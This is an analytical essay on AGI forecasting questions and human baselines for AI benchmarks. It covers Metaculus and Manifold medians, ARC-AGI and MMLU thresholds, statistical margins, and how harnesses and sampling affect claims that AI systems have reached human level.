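Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened the weaker question in January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, shows that the title once referred to AGI without the word "weakly". A single unified system has to do four things, which the text describes as easy for "a typical college-educated human":

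- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal for a program that judges can't tell from a person in a text conversation
- score at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, which requires common sense to work out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
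- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question opened in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of it on a site where people bet play money on future events, gives four conditions that "at least some humans" can meet:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine
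- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem.

Six of these requirements contain a number that a human figure could support.

| Requirement | Human figure behind it | Does the number match? |
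|---|---|---|
| Winograd-type test, 90% | The dataset must be one on which people score at least 90% | At or below the human average |
| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | Real students' scores (the mark was 600 out of 800 in 2016) | Yes, for students in the top quarter |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 24 rooms in 100 hours | None given | Unknown |
| MMLU, 90% on average | The 89.8% estimate of expert accuracy | Almost exactly |
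| MMLU, 75% in every subject | None given | Unknown |
| APPS, 90% | None given | Unknown |

The Winograd threshold is the most lenient. If people average 95% on the chosen dataset, a system can pass while scoring 5 points below them. Winograd questions usually have two possible answers, so a system that knows about 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 90%.

The SAT threshold has the best data behind it, but it doesn't fit the question's description of a task that is easy for a typical college graduate. The threshold is the 75th percentile, and three quarters of the students who take the exam score below that. College graduates probably did better than other test-takers, but it is a stretch to call that score easy for a typical graduate.

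The 90% average on MMLU is close to the expert estimate, which describes a team more than one person. The requirement of 75% in every subject may be even harder for people to meet. Different people could reach 75% in different subjects, but one person probably couldn't do so in all 57, including law, medicine and abstract algebra, without years of study.

In APPS, "interview-level" describes how difficult the problems are, not what share of them a successful job candidate would solve. That share could easily be below 90%.

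### How the medians moved in 2025 and 2026

Dated copies of the Metaculus pages give these medians.

| Date of the copy | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

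During 2025, the stronger question's median forecast shifted to a date more than three years later. It then moved most of the way back. Some of this movement may come from a change in who was forecasting. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,741 by August.

The weaker question's median date has moved less, but it has not come much closer either. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put it about 21 months away, and fifteen months later it was still 10 months away. An even earlier median date has already passed with the question still open. When a trader created Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general system on 18 October 2025.

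Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In October 2026, the middle half of the probability for the weaker question ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The start of that range was already a month in the past, which is possible because the question settles on the date when a system's capabilities were first made public, even if the judges decide later that it met the conditions. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system, such as GPT-6 Astra, would eventually qualify, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

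An average date can be much later than a median. On Manifold's copy of the stronger question, 23 traders put the expected (mean) year at 2036. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.4% chance to dates after 2199. That chance alone would add more than two years to an average but barely affects the median.

### Which conditions keep the questions open

A forecasting question with several conditions can't resolve until a system has met all of them. A reader can check whether a threshold still matters by moving it a few points and asking whether the forecast date would change.

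A slightly different threshold would almost certainly not change the forecast for SAT mathematics. An OpenAI model scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, so a system would have passed three years ago even if Anthony had set the mark at 650 instead of 600. The 90% average on MMLU was met in September 2024, when OpenAI reported 90.8% for o1. GPT-4o would have met an 88% threshold a few months earlier, but the stronger question was still open two years later.

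There is less evidence for the other scores. Systems that do graduate-level science are unlikely to struggle with Winograd questions or interview problems. The requirement of 75% in every MMLU subject is riskier, because if the answer key is wrong on more than a quarter of the questions in even one subject, a system that answered them all correctly would still miss the threshold.

The conditions attached to the scores are harder to satisfy. A system qualifies on the SAT only if its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, and an outsider can't count the exams in that text. A model could score 800 and we still wouldn't know whether it qualified, because nobody can show that it met this rule.

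Turing tests have a similar problem. Developers train commercial chatbots to say that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Even a very capable model will not pass unless somebody builds a version that pretends to be a person and stages the test, and doing so costs money and has little commercial value. However, both questions can also resolve through a "confident credible statement" from the developer that an existing system meets the conditions, so a company could settle the weaker question with an announcement.

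Traders on Manifold noticed these obstacles early. One bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the criteria included playing Montezuma's Revenge and required a single unified system to do everything.

The stronger question also requires a robot that can build the model car. The medians of the two questions were 68 months apart in October 2025 and 38 months apart a year later. If forecasters are following the conditions, most of that gap must come from the robot and the harder Turing test, since neither question has a score threshold that looks like a serious obstacle. A more accurate human baseline for MMLU or the SAT would therefore barely change either date.

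### The title or the conditions

Critics doubt that forecasters follow the conditions at all. Someone who sees "first general AI system" may base their forecast on their own idea of general AI without reading further.

There is a hint of this on the weaker question's page. In October 2025, the factors users had listed as affecting the date included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None of the listed factors mentioned Winograd questions, the SAT or Montezuma's Revenge. Few people had voted on these factors and at least one was a joke, so this is weak evidence about some 1,700 forecasters.

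The medians are also inconclusive. Between spring and October 2026, the median date for general AI moved about 21 months earlier, and during that time Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. Forecasters may have been responding to headlines, or they may have become more optimistic about robots.

A better test is to ask the same people to forecast each condition separately. A system can't be more likely to meet all four conditions by some date than to meet the hardest one. If the forecasters' median date were 2032 for the robot condition alone but 2030 for the whole question, their forecasts would be inconsistent, and it would be fair to conclude that many of them had answered the question's title rather than its conditions.

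Even careful forecasts of when a system will meet a question's conditions may not match what readers want to know. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI, although only seven people had traded. Other critics think the question is too demanding, because a system that could do all office work but couldn't assemble a model car would still transform the economy. Both complaints are reasonable. The question may be too weak because every task it requires is short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a project that takes weeks.

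The best reply is that a forecast with fixed conditions can be scored, even if the conditions are the wrong ones. The Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses a forecast without fixed conditions. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. The report grades its own predictions, and it graded the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. It counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met, a rule that nobody can apply to "AGI 2027" because it has no stated conditions.

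Written conditions also help readers see when two forecasts that seem to disagree are about different things. Lee cites LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of specialists in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median forecast is 2050, about 20 years later than the Metaculus date for "general" AI. LEAP's definition is far more demanding than the Metaculus list in everything except robotics, though its members may also be more pessimistic.

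### From an uncertain threshold to an uncertain date

When a forecast depends on a benchmark score and nobody is sure what the human score is, the forecaster should average over the possible thresholds. If *T* is the threshold and *S* is the best AI score by some date, then

P(passed by that date) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*S* ≥ *T*),

where the sum covers every threshold under consideration. This assumes that learning the right threshold would not change the forecast of the AI score.

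On ARC-AGI-2, the candidate thresholds are 53% (the independent estimate of the human average), 60% (ARC Prize's own average), 85% (the prize target) and 100% (the panel score). Suppose a forecaster gives them weights of 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%. In December 2025, the forecaster expects the best score two months later to be around 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chances of reaching the thresholds are then 88%, 69%, 2% and almost zero, and the weighted average of these chances is 54%.

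Averaging the thresholds first, and then estimating the chance that the system reaches the average, gives too low a probability. The average is 68%, and the system has a 37% chance of reaching it. But nobody proposed 68% as a threshold, and 70% of the weight is on thresholds well below it.

The actual scores rose faster than this forecaster expected. GPT-5.2 scored about 53% in December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, according to Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best score was 92.5% in July and 95% in September. Each score comes from only 120 tasks, so the table allows for uncertainty in a system's success rate on tasks of this kind, which is about 4.6 points in December and 2 points in September.

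| Threshold | Weight | December 2025 (53%) | February 2026 (84.6%) | July 2026 (92.5%) | September 2026 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 30% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 85% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | | **17%** | **75%** | **80%** | **80%** |

This forecaster's probability that AI had reached the human level passed 50% some time between the December and February results. It then stopped at 80%, because the forecaster assigns the remaining 20% to the possibility that the human level is a perfect score. If the highest attainable score is below 100%, the probability will stay at 80%.

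Someone who thinks of "human level" mainly as the panel score might use weights of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The same results would then give 6%, 29%, 40% and 40%, so the chance would never have passed 50%.

The two forecasters agree on every score but disagree about what "human level" means, which further testing can't resolve. It makes sense to weight 53% and 60%, since both are estimates of the same average and better data could show which is closer. When the choice is between an average and a panel score, publishing two labeled dates is clearer.

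### How many months a point is worth

There is a quick way to find out how much a dispute over the threshold matters:

difference in date ≈ difference in threshold / points gained per month.

The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose by about 32 points between December and February, or 16 points a month. At that rate, a 30-point difference in the threshold changes the date it is reached by about two months. The difference between a human average of 53% and one of 60% changes the date by about two weeks, and a large human study to settle which is right would have taken longer than that.

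The same dispute leads to a longer delay near the top of the scale, where the best score rose by only 10 points in the seven months from February to September. The February score missed 85% by 0.4 points, or about half a task out of 120. Anyone using 85% as the target had to wait for another result, even though 84% had already been met.

Measuring progress in percentage points exaggerates this slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly observes that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Near the top, the error rate, or the share of tasks a system gets wrong, is the better guide. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 47% to 15% in two months, to 7.5% in another five, and to 5% in two more. Progress slowed after February, but systems still halved their errors in about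 five months. To forecast when they will reach a threshold of 97% or 98%, it makes more sense to extrapolate the error rate than the score.

Humanity's Last Exam leads to a very different estimate. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.6%. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text-only questions. Measured from Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, that is a gain of about 36 points in 13 months, or 2.8 points a month. At that rate, a 30-point disagreement over the threshold moves the forecast by about 11 months. The difference is probably closer to a year, because stronger models than these two were available when the exam came out.

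In the earlier example, the choice between a mathematician who would score 24% and a team of specialists who would score 53% is a dispute of this size. At a steady pace, AI would have passed the mathematician in about August 2025 and the team in about July 2026. Even the choice of edition affects the date. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% on the corrected exam, and the gap of almost 8 points equals nearly three months of progress at this pace.

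| | ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 to February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per month | 16 | 2.8 |
| Value of a 7-point dispute | About two weeks | Two and a half months |
| Value of a 30-point dispute | About two months | About a year |

Measuring the human baseline therefore improves a forecast more on a slow benchmark than on a fast one. But a slow benchmark is also more likely to go out of use before a system reaches the threshold. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy evaluations and used a smaller version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists benchmarks from the launch graphs for OpenAI's next model, and neither Humanity's Last Exam nor ARC-AGI-2 is among them. A forecasting question about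 either needs a rule for what happens if nobody publishes new scores.

### One number, several questions

Forecasters who agree on a threshold may still disagree about which scores count. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported three top scores for ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in its contest, which used a separate set of hidden tasks, scored 24% at 20 cents a task. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A system by the company Poetiq, which ran Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that checks and improves its own answers, scored 54% at about $30 a task. Only Poetiq's system exceeded a threshold of 53%.

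Forecasting questions differ on whether a system that uses a harness qualifies. The creator of the Manifold question about a 90% score wrote three clarifications in ten days in February 2026, after trading had begun. Under these clarifications, general-purpose harnesses would count, but those built specifically for ARC-AGI would not. Traders who bought earlier may have been betting on slightly different terms.

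Cost limits cause the same problem. On a Manifold question about the first ARC-AGI, a user argued for resolving it "no" even though OpenAI's o3 had passed 85%, because the run had cost far more than the question allowed.

In June 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* put the chance at 45%, even though Gemini 3 Deep Think, a commercial system, had come within half a task of 85% four months earlier. The question describes a prize for an open-source system that reaches 85% on the private tasks with about 42 cents of computing per task, and Deep Think is not open-source. But by June, ARC Prize had dropped the 85% requirement for its grand prize, so traders also had to guess whether a prize awarded for a lower score would count.

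A question's background text can mention the human score even if the conditions don't use it. Good Judgment Open told forecasters in *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) that people had "collectively scored 100%" and that AI systems had scored far lower. "Collectively" is accurate, but a forecaster who overlooks it will overestimate how far AI trails the typical person. The winning entry scored 24%, which is 76 points below the collective human score and about 36 below the average person's.

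### How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In August 2025, Todd joined the LEAP panel and made forecasts for the end of 2026, and he later scored them against the results.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
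| METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time) | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about the two benchmarks, so the typical expert's forecast was further off than his. He predicted a time horizon of 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October. He thinks the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. He says he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last.

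Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low, but by less than the 94% score suggests. That score must come from the corrected benchmark, because the highest possible score on the original was probably no more than about 67%. A fair comparison would use the version that existed when Todd made his forecast. On that version, the clearest evidence that he guessed too low is that AI passed his end-of-2026 figure a year early.

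Prediction markets made similar mistakes. On 30 October 2025, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* linked to a question where the probability of a score of 50% or more that year was 6%. By the end of December, both GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's system had exceeded 50%, although whether they counted depended on the question's rules. In spring 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 91.4%. AI systems passed that score by July, and by October the forecasters had raised their forecast to 96.5%, with the middle half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%.

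These misses are not independent, because the same few models drove the scores on all of these tests. One surprise about the pace of progress therefore shows up several times. The misses don't show that every benchmark forecast is too low, or that the next ones will be.

Misjudging the pace of AI progress affected forecast dates on FrontierMath far more than not knowing the human score. In 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% more than three years before then. Epoch's range for the human baseline, 30% to 50%, is only 20 points wide. Even at the slow pace of progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a 20-point difference would shift the date by seven months.

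Forecasts of general AI, by contrast, have been too early. The weaker Metaculus question was still open a year after October 2025, its earlier median forecast, even though AI had beaten most forecasts of its test scores by then. Something other than test scores was probably delaying the question's resolution.

People who predict similar benchmark scores can also give different dates for AGI because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and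 Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. High scores on FrontierMath should lead someone who had expected slow progress on benchmarks to predict an earlier date, but they give Erdil much less reason to change his.

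## Judging a claim that a system has reached human level

A claim that an AI system has reached human level on a benchmark usually rests on two inferences: that its score matches people's score on the benchmark's items, and that it has the general ability the benchmark was designed to test. The second can be false even when the scores match. Evaluation should start with the score comparison, because a faulty comparison supports neither inference.

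### Six checks on the comparison

1. People and the system answered the same items, or items that somebody has shown to be equally hard for people.
2. The same attempts rule applied to both. People's average on H-ARC's evaluation tasks rises from 47.8% to 60.2% with a second answer, so a mismatch here can be worth 12 points.
3. Both had comparable time and tools, or the report states the difference, such as a code interpreter that only the system had.
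4. The report names the harness, and nobody built the answers to these particular items into it.
5. The human figure comes with a group and a statistic, such as the average of crowd workers or the median of the people who finished.
6. The gap between the two scores is larger than their joint error.

The order matters because there is no point in calculating the error of a comparison between scores on different items.

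### A lead that disappears when both errors count

ConceptARC has 480 puzzles in the same coloured-grid format as ARC-AGI, 30 on each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models' results on these puzzles with those of online participants in an earlier study. With one answer per puzzle, people averaged 73.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% at medium reasoning effort, and the paper concludes that it surpassed human accuracy.

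The standard error of o3's score is about √(0.771 × 0.229 / 480), or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±3.8 points. If the human average were exact, the 4.1-point lead would just exceed that margin. But the human average has an error too, and independent errors combine as

joint margin = √(system's margin² + human margin²).

The paper gives no margin for the human average. The table shows what the joint margin would be for different numbers of participants, assuming people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

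| Participants | Human margin | Joint margin | Does the 4.1-point lead exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error ignored | 0 | ±3.8 | Yes |
| 580 | ±1.6 | ±4.1 | Borderline |
| 200 | ±2.8 | ±4.7 | No |
| 100 | ±3.9 | ±5.4 | No |

A margin of error of only 1.6 points in the human score is enough to make o3's lead inconclusive. The formula treats the two scores as independent, though. If people and o3 found the same puzzles hard, a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would give a smaller margin of error, and Beger and colleagues have published the data needed to make it. The result also depends on the settings, since o3 scored 75.6% with Python tools but 68.3% at low effort, which is below the human average. The safest conclusion is that o3 at medium effort and the participants did about equally well.

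A score's margin of error is wider on a shorter test. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI has overtaken people on ARC-AGI-2 in both capability and cost. On cost, it points to GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, while participants earned $5 a task plus a fee for showing up. GPT-5.2 was clearly cheaper, but its score on 120 tasks has a margin of ±9 points. That range includes both the 53% and the 60% estimates of the human average, so we can't tell from this score whether GPT-5.2 or the average person did better.

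### The o3 preview and the o3 that people could use

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test an unreleased preview of o3 on the first ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. At prices that ARC Prize later revised, the first run cost about $27 per task and the second $4,560, roughly 170 times as much. A person cost about $5 per task.

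Only the second score passed 85%, the prize target that people had mistaken for the human average. Both scores are above the measured human averages of 60% to 64%, but those averages come from the public evaluation tasks, so the comparison fails the first check. ARC Prize also ran the preview on the 400 public evaluation tasks that H-ARC's crowd workers had attempted, which allows a better comparison. The preview scored 82.8% with six samples, against 60.2% for people with two answers. The joint margin is about ±5 points, so the 23-point lead is far too large to be chance. A lead would remain even if everyone who dropped out of H-ARC had solved their remaining tasks.

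Some doubt remains about how training affected the preview's score. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, and the answers to the public evaluation tasks had been online for years. The preview scored 7 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks, but there were only 100 semi-private tasks, so the gap is about one and a half standard errors.

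The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort, it answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so the score could have been as high as 60%.

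At high effort, o3 returned only 37 answers, 82% of which were right. Counting the missing tasks as failures gives a score of about 30%, and counting them as successes gives 93%. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back first were more often correct. Quoting 82% as o3's score would be the same mistake as basing a human average only on the people who finished.

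Verified scores for models called "o3" range from 41% to 88% on the same 100 tasks. The preview outperformed the average crowd worker. The sampling margin of about ±10 points makes it impossible to tell whether the released model at medium effort did too.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, with two harnesses.

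| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

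The difference comes from memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these settings about five weeks before the launch. It explains that the official harness at the time discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

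OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and lists its 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says that Astra used OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points instead of 92. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, so the gain with those settings was probably at least 60 points. The launch table exaggerates the improvement, but it is still very large when both models are tested the same way.

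The 99.9% is also the highest score from six runs. If six runs are equally good, the highest score will on average be about 1.3 standard errors above their mean. A draft of the announcement gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats as a discrepancy. ARC Prize's table suggests a more ordinary explanation, because 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort.

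OpenAI and ARC Prize said nearly the same thing about how Astra compared with humans, but disagreed about what followed from it. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many actions on average. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day say AGI arrived with this model, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

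The right harness depends on the comparison. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which helps to rank models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because the human participants could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a model can't do this if the harness discards its reasoning.

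Other harnesses give the model too much help. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize notes that its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A harness can even contain the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game its testers already knew. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games, and describes it as the maximum human intelligence built into a harness. Such scores reflect the programmer's ability as much as the model's. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use them through its programming interface, so this objection applies only weakly to the 99.9% score.

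The choice of human statistic also matters here. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra beat that score with either harness, and it fell short of the median finisher, which corresponds to 100%, only with the Standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but others can check its estimate against the same logs.

### Are equal conditions fair?

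On ConceptARC, whether o3 outscores people depends on what counts as equal conditions. People saw the puzzles as pictures, while o3 received the grids as tables of numbers, each standing for a colour. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the pictures instead, its score at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, or to 29.2% with Python tools. People therefore lead by at least 44 points if equal conditions require the same pictures, but o3 leads by 4 points if they require only the same information.

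When the claim is about reasoning, it seems reasonable to test people and the system each in a format they can read well. A person who had to find shapes in a 30-by-30 table of digits would probably do much worse, though nobody in this study tried it. When the claim is that a system can take over work that depends on looking at things, the relevant score is the one it gets on pictures.

Whether to include human fatigue in the comparison also depends on the claim. A person may do worse on the fortieth puzzle after working on 39 others, whereas o3 received each ConceptARC puzzle as a separate request, with no memory of the others. If the claim is about replacing workers, fatigue should be included, because workers get tired on the job. If it is about what people are able to do, they should be tested in short sessions with breaks.

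How to count samples is harder to settle, but a sensible rule is to count only the answers a system submits, provided it chooses them without help from the answer key. It may seem unfair that the o3 preview drew 1,024 samples for a task when people got two answers, but people also try out and reject ideas before they commit to an answer, and nobody counts those as attempts.

A system's score can depend heavily on how its answer is chosen from many samples. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being right. Among 1,024 samples, about 100 will be right, so a developer who counts the task as solved if any sample matches the answer key will almost always record a success. If the system must instead submit its most common answer, it will succeed only if no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

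Even if the rule on attempts is fair, a large budget can make a weak method look strong. But restricting a model to human limits would mean testing a system that nobody intends to use. Developers can avoid this choice by publishing scores at several budgets, including one close to what a person costs, which for the o3 preview would have been $5 a task. Limits matter most when the claim is about efficiency, as it is under ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

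### From a matching score to a general ability

A model's test performance can differ from its underlying competence, as a person's can. Beger and colleagues tried to measure this gap by asking each model to state in words the rule behind its answer. The participants in the earlier study had also written down their rules when they solved a puzzle. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples by some unintended pattern, and those that did not fit the examples.

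In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

With text input, medium effort and Python tools, o3 and Gemini gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of their correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so with about 19%. People did so with about 7%. Two systems can therefore have the same score while one relies much more on patterns that may fail elsewhere.

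The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. If they were unintended or wrong as often as the rules that could be classified, the figure would be about 9%. Classifying the rules also required judgement, although four people who independently classified a sample agreed on 85% of the rules on average.

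The rule a model writes down also may not be the one it used to find its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the written rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is some evidence that the model used the rule, but it could still have reached the answer another way and written a plausible rule afterward.

With pictures, by contrast, o3's score understated how many of the intended rules it had recognised. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, often because it misread the size of the grid.

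A second way to test for general ability is to see whether a high score carries over to a new test of the same ability. People average about 60% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though the two studies differed in procedure. At medium effort, the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The abilities it used on ARC-AGI-1 were therefore narrower than those people use.

The same pattern still appears in smaller models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores:

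| Model, with date of entry | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small are far above the human average on the grid puzzles and far below it on the games. The harness might explain part of the low game scores. But even if a better harness tripled DeepSeek's score, as one did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would be about 17%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester.

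The leading models now do well on all three tests, which makes it harder to dismiss their scores as narrow tricks. But they may not do as well on a fourth test that nobody has trained for. By ARC Prize's standard, AGI arrives only when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Doing well on every existing benchmark therefore wouldn't prove that a system is AGI, because a new benchmark could still reveal such a task.

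### Disputes since October 2026

Recent arguments have mostly been about general ability, now that the scores themselves are harder to dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a player to work out the goal of a game without instructions. Yet thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback, with no human comparison, but such a failure would matter if skill at inferring goals in games doesn't carry over to ordinary requests.

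In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue more broadly that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can grade as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of useful work. It is weaker evidence about whether a system has reached human level, because people also do worse on messy tasks, and a comparison would need their success rate on the same tasks.

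Other claims lack the details needed for even the first check. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with Claude. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and presented no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while fully autonomous cars still don't exist. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one commenter objected that the teenager had also had 17 years of training.

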